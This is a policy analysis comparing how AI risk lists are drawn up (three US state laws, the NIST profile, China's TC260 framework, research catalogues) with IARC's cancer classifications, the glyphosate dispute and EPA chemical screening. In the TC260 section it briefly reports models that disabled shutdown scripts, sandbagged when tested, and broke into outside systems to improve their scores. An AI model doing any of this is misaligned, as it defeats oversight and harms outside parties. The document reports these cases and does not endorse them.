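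New York's amended act and the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois gives developers until 2028 to publish frameworks and hire independent auditors.

The states differ more in their plans for revision. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Officials will therefore review who must comply, but they have no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets out what those companies must look for. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth is a practical reason to review who must comply, but the dangers may change just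 as quickly.

New York and Illinois chose a broader review. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state's emergency management agency the same task from 2029. In all three states, only the legislature can change the definition.

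The evidence those reviewers have will depend on what companies must report. The three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Serious harm of an unlisted kind could easily fall outside these categories. California's yearly incident report will therefore mostly contain evidence about dangers that legislators had already thought of. New York and Illinois let officials add anything they consider relevant to frontier model safety, which could correct this bias if the officials look for unlisted harms.

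### NIST's twelve risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a much broader list in July 2024. Its Generative AI Profile, also known as AI 600-1, names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
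- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on a system
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

NIST's staff drew on a large public working group and on comments on a draft. They also stated what evidence a risk needed to be included, which neither the Code nor the state laws did. The profile covers risks that already had an empirical basis when NIST wrote it and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, which helps explain why it omits loss of control. Outsiders can apply this rule even if they disagree with it. Under the same rule, the case for including loss of control has been much stronger since the Hugging Face break-in.

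The profile is voluntary. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for it, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The revocation did not itself withdraw the profile, but the Trump administration has since told NIST to revise the parent framework. NIST had allowed for later additions to the profile but set no date for considering them.

### China's yearly revisions

China has revised its list more often than anyone else. TC260, the national committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. The reason, according to the text of the first version in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, is that the risks and people's perception of them change as the technology changes.

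*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes two groups of risks in version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. "Inherent" risks came from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems, while "application" risks covered cyberspace, the physical world, cognition and ethics. Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks for wider effects on society, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

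*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes what changed inside those groups. A vague reference to employment in version 1.0 became a direct warning that demand for traditional labour would fall sharply. TC260 discussed the dangers of openly released models for the first time, including how easily criminals could train malicious versions. It also wrote in more detail about terrorists acquiring weapons knowledge and about humans losing control of advanced systems. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks with no clear order of priority. It did introduce a grading scheme, but the three factors (how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it) grade particular uses of AI, so they don't help anyone decide whether job losses or weapons deserve more attention.

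TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three groups and adds separate headings for AI agents and for "embodied" AI, such as robots. The agent entries cover misuse of permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. The robot entries range from misleading sensor data to failures that spread through a group of machines. Boxed passages describe some of the evidence. One cites unnamed industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. Readers can see roughly what prompted the entry, but they can't check the reports without knowing which ones they are.

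Another entry shows how a government's interests can shape a list. Among the inherent risks, TC260 includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. This could harm Chinese developers, but it is unlike risks such as biased training data and hidden flaws in chips, and it counts as a safety risk only under a very broad definition of safety.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, guided the work. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a copy of the official announcement, says TC260 brought in specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. The framework is not binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. The framework can also lead to firmer rules quite quickly.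 Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

Annual revision makes it easy to add agents soon after they become important, but also to add whatever worried officials that year. In its preface, TC260 attributes the new version to changes in the technology, namely longer task planning, better tool use and more automated cyberattacks. Without a stated test for adding an item, however, outsiders can't tell how much those changes influenced the revision compared with the publicity around them.

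### What the research catalogues count

Researchers have tried to avoid such choices by collecting every risk anyone has written about. The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Peter Slattery and colleagues released in August 2024. They looked for existing classifications of AI risk by searching academic databases, following citations and asking experts, then copied out each risk. The first version held 777 risks from 43 documents, and by 2025 the repository held more than 1,600. The team sorts the risks by subject and cause, including whether a human or an AI causes the harm and whether anyone intends it.

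Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, used a narrower search, for large-scale harms. They tested two sets of search terms, kept the one with the higher share of relevant results (about 25 percent, against 13 percent), and ran it in three databases. The search returned 1,781 documents, which fell to 1,452 after they removed duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all 1,452 titles and abstracts. They examined 112 documents more closely and kept 86, from which they drew 13 categories and 50 sources of risk.

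The risk categories in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy include loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage, concentration of power, and harm to animals or to AI systems capable of suffering. They list the categories alphabetically and decline to judge whether any of them is plausible or important. They hope policymakers will use the taxonomy to set priorities, but policymakers would have to make those judgements themselves to do so.

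A catalogue of this kind helps a regulator check that it hasn't forgotten something. The number of papers that mention a risk shows how much attention it gets, not how likely or severe it is. Suppose thirty papers mention one danger because they all cite the same famous experiment, while three papers each report a new experiment on another. The first danger gets ten times as many mentions, though the second has three times as many experiments behind it. A paper arguing that a danger is exaggerated also counts as a mention. Researchers write about what funders will pay for and what they can publish, so an old, well-understood hazard may attract few new papers, and a new one has had no time to attract any.

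The MIT repository is especially prone to double counting because it is compiled from other people's lists. A risk gets another entry whenever a new framework borrows it from an old one. The Uuk taxonomy can miss relevant studies because its search terms were English-only phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "existential harm" and "societal impact". A careful study of fraud losses would not appear in the results if it used no such phrases.

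The International AI Safety Report comes closest to weighing the evidence. More than 100 experts contribute to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the second edition came out in February 2026. For each risk, from biological weapons and cyberattacks to loss of control and effects on jobs, they describe what studies have found and where the evidence is limited. They make no policy recommendations and don't decide which risks belong on a list, so they don't have to specify how much evidence is enough to include one.

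That restraint is reasonable for a scientific review backed by dozens of governments, but it leaves a step to others. The EU's drafters partly skipped that step when they used the report's interim version in their coverage test, because a danger counts as mentioned even where scientists write that the evidence for it is disputed.

| List | Who wrote it | Evidence behind the choice of risks | Legal force | How it can change |
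|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Outside experts chosen by the AI Office | Not published item by item | Voluntary, under a binding Act | Review that the chairs wanted within about two years |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Expert report and hearings, cited in general terms | Binding | New legislation; yearly review covers only who must comply |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature and governor | None cited for the three pathways | Binding from January 2027 | New legislation; yearly recommendations from 2028 |
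| Illinois SB 315 | State legislature | None cited for the three pathways | Binding from January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | New legislation; yearly recommendations from 2029 |
| NIST profile | Agency staff and a public working group | Only risks with existing empirical evidence | Voluntary | Revision by NIST, no fixed date |
| China's framework | TC260, guided by the internet regulator | Unnamed reports and tests for some entries | Voluntary, but feeds into standards | New version every year so far |
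| MIT repository | Academic researchers | Existing classifications of risk | None | Periodic updates |
| Uuk taxonomy | Academic researchers | 86 documents | None | Further versions planned |
| International AI Safety Report | International panel of experts | Published research, with its gaps described | None | New editions |

### Do the lists agree independently?

Every list in the table includes CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in some form, and all but NIST's include loss of control. The lists differ more on other risks. The EU requires manipulation to be assessed, while the three state definitions omit it. NIST's profile, China's framework and both research catalogues include discrimination, but no list in the table requires it to be assessed.

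Many documents list the same three items, and this agreement is stronger evidence if the authors reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is serious, and that an expert body is three times as likely to list a serious danger as a harmless one. One listing raises the chance to about 14 percent, and four independent listings raise it to about 81 percent. If the other three bodies copied the first, the chance is still about 14 percent.

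The three state laws should count as one listing, since New York and Illinois took California's definition almost word for word. The American and European lists are not fully separate either, because both governments started partly from dangers that companies had chosen to study. According to California's findings, the leading developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law made them compulsory. The EU Code's chairs also built on company frameworks.

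Some people also worked on more than one of these documents. Bengio leads the international report and helped write the Code's safety chapter. Slattery led the MIT repository and co-authored the Uuk taxonomy. Uuk and colleagues took some of their search terms from the AI Act and its examples of systemic risk, so using their taxonomy to confirm the EU's choices would partly mean checking the Act against itself. The Act's preamble, which they reprint, attributes the concern about CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control to "international approaches".

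China's framework is the best evidence of independent agreement. Its drafters answer to a government with different interests, and Sheehan and Singer say that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Officials with those priorities had no obvious need to include loss of control or weapons knowledge, yet they gave both more space in 2025. They probably made their own judgement, but they can read the same papers as everyone else, and the incidents in version 3.0 closely resemble ones that Western developers and researchers have reported. If those reports turned out to be misleading, the evidence for both the Chinese and Western entries would be weaker.

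Copying lets a company follow one definition in three states, and a legislature with few technical staff may do better with borrowed wording than with its own. But copying also spreads mistakes. All three state laws now appear to leave out cyberattacks that a human supervises, and some of the legislatures may have passed the wording without considering the gap.

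## How do cancer agencies weigh evidence before they list a substance?

The cancer agency IARC publishes the rules its experts use to reach a verdict from individual studies. An outsider can therefore trace how the experts evaluated a substance and find the exact step they disagree with. California's legislators, by contrast, left little record of why their definition covers some dangers and not others.

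### How a substance reaches a meeting

Anyone can nominate an "agent", IARC's term for anything that might cause cancer, such as a chemical, a virus, a job or a habit. Under the agency's guidance for nominators (IARC, 2024), selection requires evidence that people are exposed to the agent and evidence or suspicion that it causes cancer. An outside advisory group reviews the nominations roughly every five years, though IARC can consider an urgent one at any time.

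The most recent group met in March 2024. Its 28 scientists, from 22 countries, sorted more than 200 candidates into high, medium and no priority. Berrington de González, Masten, Bhatti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* that the group looked for evidence that people encounter the agent today, and then applied a stricter version of the cancer test. It asked whether existing studies could support a first classification or change an old one. For a new agent, one kind of evidence, such as a study in rats, could be enough. A candidate nominated on suspicion alone is unlikely to be reviewed.

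The group gave microplastics no priority, for example, because the existing evidence did not appear to support a classification, not because it thought them harmless. IARC's experts review other people's studies, so a meeting about a barely studied material would probably end in "not classifiable". The drawback is that a neglected hazard stays off the list until somebody pays for the research. The attention researchers give a hazard can therefore affect whether IARC reviews it, even if it has no effect on the verdict.

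The advisory group also rated far more agents high priority than medium priority, with about 120 entries in the first table and 17 in the second. IARC's three meetings for 2026 covered seven agents in total, and at that pace the agency would need about 17 years to evaluate everything on the high-priority list. IARC therefore makes much of the choice itself. It picks agents from the group's recommendations according to the available research and "current public health priorities", and explains its reasons at the front of each volume. By 2024 it had not evaluated a pesticide since 2015 or an infectious agent since 2012, and 29 high-priority candidates had built up in those two categories.

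About a year before a meeting, IARC announces the agents it will review and asks for data and experts. It then recruits a working group of specialists whom it judges free of conflicts of interest, and they meet in Lyon for about eight days. Separate subgroups examine human exposure to the agent, cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and the biological mechanisms by which it might cause cancer. Someone with no connection to a study must lead the discussion of it. Every subgroup except the one on exposure proposes a grade for its evidence. The whole group debates and adopts the grades, and the chair proposes an overall classification using the published rules. The group aims for consensus, by which IARC means broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity.

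In general the experts may use only studies that anyone can read. Companies hold many unpublished studies of pesticides and medicines, and IARC invites them to release these through their regulators. The experts will consider such a study only if enough of it is public for an outsider to check its quality and whether the company reported its results selectively.

### The rules for combining evidence

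IARC calls each of the three kinds of cancer evidence a "stream", and the experts grade each one before they combine them.

Human evidence is "sufficient" if studies link the agent to cancer and the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that something else explains the link, as when workers exposed to a solvent also smoke more than other people. The evidence is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the experts cannot rule out all three. It is "inadequate" if the studies are poor, contradictory or missing.

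Animal evidence normally counts as sufficient when the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if both sexes develop more tumours.

Mechanistic evidence concerns what the agent does in the body or in cells. The experts look for properties that known carcinogens tend to share, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation. They grade this evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. If it is strong, they also record whether it comes from people exposed to the agent, from human cells or tissues, or from other experimental systems such as rodents, and this source can decide the agent's final group.

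| Human studies | Animal studies | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any other grade | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
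| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent works like a known or probable carcinogen | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in other experimental systems only, limited or inadequate | Group 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2B |
| Any other combination | | | Group 3, not classifiable |

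Strong mechanistic evidence can also lower a classification if it shows that the tumours in animals arise in a way that doesn't occur in people. An agent that would have been in Group 2A on limited human and sufficient animal evidence then drops to 2B, and one that would have been in 2B on animal evidence alone drops to Group 3. Similar reasoning led American officials to remove the sweetener saccharin from their own list of carcinogens.

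IARC often places an agent in Group 3 because nobody has done the necessary research, so the classification does not mean the agent is safe. When an agent has passed demanding tests, the experts may add a sentence saying that it is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity, but IARC has no separate group for such agents.

The people who judge a substance do not write these rules. In November 2018, a separate group of 21 advisers from 10 countries met to recommend changes to the previous version (IARC, 2019). Their expertise ranged from epidemiology to the philosophy of science, and they considered written comments from the public.

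### Three chemicals from 2026

In March 2026 a working group of 12 experts applied the rules to three chemicals that IARC had never evaluated. Tris(chloropropyl) phosphate (TCPP) is a flame retardant common in furniture foam. Manufacturers use butyraldehyde to make other chemicals and to flavour food, and cumyl hydroperoxide to make plastics, rubber and solvents. The grades below come from IARC (2026), a Q&A on the meeting. The last column shows what the rules would have produced if the mechanistic evidence had been weak.

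| Chemical | Human studies | Animal studies | Mechanistic evidence | Group | Group with weak mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPP | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, including in human cells | 2A | 2B |
| Butyraldehyde | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems | 2B | 2B |
| Cumyl hydroperoxide | Inadequate | Limited | Strong, including in human cells | 2B | 3 |

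TCPP caused liver tumours in mice of both sexes and in male rats, and uterine tumours in female rats, according to Lachenmeier, Arrandale, DeMarini and colleagues (2026) in *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide*. Tumours in two species and both sexes easily met the standard for sufficient animal evidence. The human studies were much less useful. Six of them compared people with cancer, mostly of the thyroid, with people without it, but the findings were inconsistent and the measurements of exposure were doubtful.

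On that evidence alone, TCPP would have been in Group 2B. It moved up to 2A because it also damaged DNA in human primary cells, which come directly from a person rather than from a line grown in a laboratory for many generations. The damaged cells were blood cells and cells from the veins of umbilical cords. A chemical that causes tumours in rats might do so only because of some peculiarity of rats. Damage to human DNA makes that less likely, though tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a person would develop cancer.

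Butyraldehyde had the same grades for human and animal studies as TCPP. Rats of both sexes developed nasal cancers after breathing it for two years. This was the only study, in one species, but the experts judged it well conducted, and under the rules that was enough for the animal grade. The mechanistic evidence was also strong, but it came mainly from rodents. Some experiments with human cells supported it, but they were not enough for the higher description.

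Whether butyraldehyde is classed as "probably" (Group 2A) or "possibly" carcinogenic depends on how many experiments on human cells count as enough. Under IARC's rules, evidence can include "one or a few" such experiments and still be classed as coming from experimental systems, but IARC doesn't specify how many would be enough. A few new laboratory results could therefore move butyraldehyde to Group 2A without any new cancer cases in people or rats.

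Cumyl hydroperoxide would not have received a cancer classification without mechanistic evidence. Its animal evidence came from two studies of female mice that used a design called initiation–promotion, in which researchers first treat the animals with something that starts the process of cancer, then test whether another chemical helps tumours develop. Under the rules, this design provides only limited evidence, because the tested chemical may not be able to start a cancer by itself. But cumyl hydroperoxide also damaged DNA in human white blood cells, and strong mechanistic evidence is enough for Group 2B, whatever its source.

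Evidence streams that are judged separately can still depend on the same study. Lachenmeier and colleagues cite one two-year rat study both for butyraldehyde's nasal tumours and for some of the inflammation that counted as mechanistic evidence, so a serious flaw in that study would weaken both streams. The overlap mattered little in this case, because the two streams together led to no higher group than either would have alone. The human-cell evidence that raised TCPP to 2A didn't come from the animal study that found the tumours, so a flaw in one study was less likely to weaken both streams.

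### Certainty and size

The most common objection to IARC's list is that it groups agents by how sure experts are that they cause cancer, while most readers want to know how dangerous they are. Smoking and secondhand smoke are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous.

A ranking by certainty can reverse the order of importance. Suppose that an agent in Group 1 definitely causes 10 extra cancers for every million people exposed. Another agent, in Group 2B, has only a 20 percent chance of being carcinogenic, but if it is, it causes 1,000 extra cancers per million. The expected toll of the Group 2B agent is 200 per million, twenty times that of the Group 1 agent, yet a health ministry that worked down the list from the top would address the Group 1 agent first.

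IARC accepts this description but denies that it is a fault. In its answers about the 2026 meeting, it says that the cancer risk from agents in the same group "may be very different", depending on the exposure and the strength of the effect at that exposure. It leaves national authorities to assess the risk under particular conditions of use.

Dividing the work this way makes practical sense because a single group of experts can answer for every country whether TCPP can cause cancer. The risk, however, depends on how much TCPP people absorb, which is highest in workers who handle the foam and, among the general public, in young children who often put their hands in their mouths. The risk will differ between a country with strict limits on flame retardants and a country with none, and it will change in both when manufacturers change their products.

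The defence is weaker for the names of the groups. Under IARC's rules, "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning and only mark stronger and weaker evidence. Hardly anyone outside the field will read "probably carcinogenic to humans" that way. IARC applied the phrase to TCPP even though the human evidence was inadequate, and the rules do not require the experts to think it more likely than not that TCPP causes cancer in people. IARC could have avoided much of this confusion by naming the groups after the strength of the evidence.

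Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer at UB Greensfelder, makes this complaint in *IARC's Precautionary Science*, a much broader attack on the agency. He wrote it for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group. He argues that IARC's classifications "effectively generate lawsuits" and suggests that the United States might withdraw its support for the programme. Companies sued over cancer would gain a great deal if judges took his advice, so his claims need checking against IARC's rules.

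Some criticisms of IARC hold up. Schachtman objects that it requires much less evidence to call something a carcinogen than to conclude that it isn't one. For butyraldehyde, IARC found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals from one study of one species. To find that the evidence suggested no such effect, it would have needed well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species. Some asymmetry makes sense, since a study can always miss a small effect, and for a list that only informs people, a false alarm is usually less harmful than a miss. But it does mean that IARC's list will lean towards false alarms. Schachtman is also right that IARC's deliberations are closed. IARC does not release its drafts because, it says, they could give a misleading impression of the final consensus.

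Two of Schachtman's other claims conflict with IARC's rules and California law. IARC requires each review to give or cite its search terms and its criteria for including and excluding studies, and to record why studies were left out. Schachtman nonetheless writes that working groups often lack transparent criteria. He may think that the experts apply the criteria badly, but showing that would require evidence from particular reviews. California's law on cancer warnings exempts a business that can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, yet he writes as if IARC's labels trigger warnings regardless of the actual risk.

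The American Chemistry Council (2018), which represents the chemical industry, proposed a more specific remedy, procedures that would let a hazard classification depend on the dose and on how the agent enters the body. IARC might then have described butyraldehyde as a possible carcinogen when inhaled, and left open whether it is one when eaten as a flavouring. Manufacturers would benefit from narrower labels, but readers would also learn more from them. However, estimating effects at doses lower than anyone has studied requires assumptions about how quickly the danger falls, and IARC excludes such extrapolation from its experts' task. When it revised its rules, it left dose out of the classification groups.

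### The glyphosate dispute

In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Studies had linked the chemical to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, and the group graded this human evidence as limited. It graded the animal evidence as sufficient and the mechanistic evidence as strong.

According to the law firm Dechert, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly reached the opposite conclusion since 1991, that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in humans. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, also disagreed with IARC. Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) approvingly quotes a passage in which the US Supreme Court noted that regulators in the EU, Canada, Australia and Japan share the EPA's view.

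People often explain the dispute by saying that IARC studied the hazard and the regulators studied the risk. This explanation fits one of the bodies involved well. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization decided that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk "from exposure through the diet", which is compatible with IARC's finding about the hazard. A website critical of IARC nevertheless reported the panel's decision under the headline *Contradicting IARC, World Health Organization says glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2016).

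The explanation doesn't work for the EPA. Its conclusion that glyphosate is "not likely to cause cancer in humans" is about what the chemical can do, so it conflicts with IARC's. EFSA likewise concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. The two agencies disagreed with IARC partly because they considered different evidence. IARC relied on studies that anyone could read. The regulators also had unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to get their products approved. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients.

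Company studies often have to follow standard laboratory protocols, and excluding a careful experiment merely because it is unpublished throws information away. But outsiders can't check studies that aren't public, and manufacturers have an interest in the results. IARC considers such studies once enough of their content is public. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it gives companies little reason to release results that would hurt them.

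IARC's rules show how far apart the two sides are. Under the current table, limited human evidence is enough for Group 2A when combined with either sufficient animal evidence or strong mechanistic evidence. IARC found both for glyphosate, so it would stay in Group 2A if either one were downgraded. To move it to Group 3, a critic would have to lower all three grades, or lower the human grade and show that the animal tumours arise in a way that doesn't occur in people. Even then, Group 3 means "not classifiable", which is a weaker claim than the EPA's "not likely".

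The 2016 panel addressed all three of IARC's streams of evidence, but it limited two of them by dose or by route. In the passage that the Genetic Literacy Project quotes, the panel found no potential to cause cancer in rodents "at human-relevant doses" and no genetic damage in mammals that had swallowed the chemical, and it took account of studies of exposed workers. Someone deciding between the panel and IARC can ask whether those limits are appropriate. They probably are for a shopper, but they may not be for a farm worker who gets the spray on their skin.

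Two careful experts can still disagree about whether human evidence is limited or inadequate, and none of this shows which side has read the studies correctly. But fixing the rules for combining grades beforehand makes it harder for experts to choose a verdict first and justify it afterwards. IARC adopted its current table seven years before anyone used it on TCPP. The EU's AI drafters published their ten criteria a month after their first list of risks, so outsiders can't be sure that the drafters didn't choose the criteria to fit the list.

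### What followed the listing

IARC's list imposes no duties, but Dechert describes its 2015 classification of glyphosate as "triggering" a wave of lawsuits against Monsanto, which makes Roundup. John Durnell, who developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for two decades, won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. By July 2026 a judge had given preliminary approval to a $7.25 billion settlement of other claims, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

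Monsanto appealed against Durnell's award and won in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two in June 2026 (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*, 2026). The court held that federal law bars state failure-to-warn claims when the EPA has approved a pesticide's label without requiring a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The ruling didn't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, but it makes the quality of the EPA's own assessment more important, since state juries can no longer second-guess the label on this point.

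A federal appeals court overturned the EPA's decision on glyphosate's safety because the agency had not adequately considered the harm to people and endangered species. The court also set a deadline for a new assessment, and the EPA withdrew the decision when it could not meet that deadline, according to Food Safety Magazine. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) reports that the court objected in part because the EPA had departed from its own published guidelines for assessing cancer. The Center campaigns against pesticides, but its account of the ruling illustrates how written rules allow judges who know little toxicology to check whether an agency did what it promised.

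European regulators have approved glyphosate for another ten years. PAN Europe, another group that campaigns against pesticides, complains that the regulators ignored early results from a large rat study by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy. The institute published the full study as *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate* (2025). IARC's advisory group had looked at glyphosate again in 2024, before the full study appeared, and saw no evidence that would change its classification.

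The latest American reviews left out the step of combining the evidence. In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked government scientists to review whether glyphosate causes cancer, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), which did the work. *Glyphosate Systematic Review Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) set out the methods for reviewing the human studies in advance. The scientists sent a draft to outside reviewers in February and revised it in April. They had planned to finish by formally grading the strength of the evidence, but the institute dropped the grades when it decided to turn the work into journal articles.

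When the reviews came out in November 2026, readers drew their own conclusions. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) reported that the scientists had linked glyphosate-based weedkillers to blood cancers in people and several types of tumour in animals. Cynthia Curl, a public health professor at Boise State University, told the outlet that the articles essentially showed sufficient evidence in animals and "probable evidence in humans", although IARC has no "probable" grade for human studies. The Center for Biological Diversity said the findings mirrored IARC's.

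In the blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, Health Nerd (2026) pointed out that the same reviews contained no new data, and found little support in them for a link with cancer. He also noted that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who runs the department that asked for the reviews, had argued for about a decade that glyphosate is dangerous. A formal grade would not have ended this argument, but Curl and Health Nerd could then have argued about whether the human evidence deserved, say, "limited" without also having to argue about what the scientists had concluded.

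The EPA is preparing a new assessment of glyphosate, which it expects to finish early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026). In August 2026 it published the results of its search for relevant research and asked for comments (EPA, 2026). Both sides can therefore point out a missing study before they know how the agency will weigh it.

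## How do chemical regulators narrow thousands of candidates to a short list with duties?

IARC's experts start with a substance that somebody has already chosen. The EPA, which regulates drinking water and pesticides, starts with more than 20,000 chemicals, too many to review closely. It runs quick tests on all of them and more demanding tests only on those that remain. The Stockholm Convention and the EU's Candidate List also work in stages, but divide the work differently.

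Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings and stain-resistant fabrics, has been through all three procedures. It belongs to the PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that resist water, heat and stains and mostly break down very slowly.

### The American list for drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act, as amended in 1996, requires the EPA to publish a Contaminant Candidate List every five years. The list covers unregulated contaminants that occur, or probably occur, in public water supplies and may need regulation. Listing a contaminant puts no new duties on water suppliers, according to EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminants Candidate List 5 (CCL 5)* (2022). The list is a watch tier, a lower list of candidates that officials study or monitor before deciding whether to impose full duties.

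The latest completed list is the fifth, from November 2022. The EPA published a draft of the sixth in April 2026 and took comments until June. The counts come from two EPA documents, *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 5 Draft* (2021), whose totals did not change in the final version, and *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 6--Draft* (2026).

| Stage | Fifth list | Sixth list (draft) |
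|---|---|---|
| Chemicals at the start | 21,894 | 25,305 |
| Pool after the first screening, before exclusions | 305 | 274 |
| Chemicals that scientists reviewed one by one | 214 | 213 |
| Chemicals listed individually | 66 | 75 |
| Chemical groups listed | 3 | 4 |
| Microbes listed, after a separate screening | 12 | 9 |

To build the starting set for the fifth list, EPA staff took every chemical that appeared in any of 43 databases and studies. They then scored each chemical on 22 kinds of toxicity data and 13 kinds of occurrence data, up to a maximum of 14,050 points. The most relevant data earned the most points. For occurrence, this was the highest concentration found in treated water divided by the lowest concentration that a health agency considers worrying. Indirect signs, such as how many tonnes companies produce, earned fewer points.

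The EPA advanced the 250 highest-scoring chemicals, plus two more because of a tie. The cut-off of 3,320 points reflects how many chemicals the staff could review and doesn't mark a level of danger. The staff added 53 chemicals the public had nominated, without scoring them first. They then removed chemicals the agency was already dealing with, pesticides that had left the market and don't last in the environment, and chemicals they planned to list as part of a group. They also dropped 13 nominated chemicals because nobody had measured them in water. Two teams of seven scientists examined the remaining 214 and agreed to list 66.

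The close review therefore covered about 1 percent of the starting set, which saved a lot of work. But a chemical's score is the sum of its points, so one that toxicologists have studied in many ways can outscore an equally toxic one that they have neglected. The EPA tried to limit this by letting a chemical through on strong occurrence data or strong toxicity data alone. A chemical with neither still has almost no chance unless somebody nominates it. One of the 22 kinds of health data, "PubMed articles", is apparently a count of the scientific papers about a chemical. It carries little weight, but it measures how much attention a chemical has received more directly than how toxic it is.

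### From the list to a legal limit

Every five years the EPA must also decide, for at least five of the listed contaminants, whether to regulate them. A contaminant qualifies for regulation if it may harm health, if it occurs often enough and at high enough levels to matter (or very probably does), and if regulation offers a "meaningful opportunity" to reduce the risk. The head of the EPA alone decides whether the last condition is met. After a final decision to regulate, the agency has 24 months to propose a limit and 18 more to finalize it, with a possible extension of nine months.

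The evidence on occurrence comes largely from a monitoring programme. In each five-year round, the EPA can order water suppliers to test for up to 30 unregulated contaminants. All suppliers serving more than 10,000 people take part, as does a sample of the smallest. Those in between take part if money and laboratory capacity allow. The results go into a public database. In the 2023 to 2025 round, suppliers tested for lithium and 29 PFAS. Suppliers send in samples without having to judge whether lithium is dangerous, and the EPA gets figures it can compare across the country.

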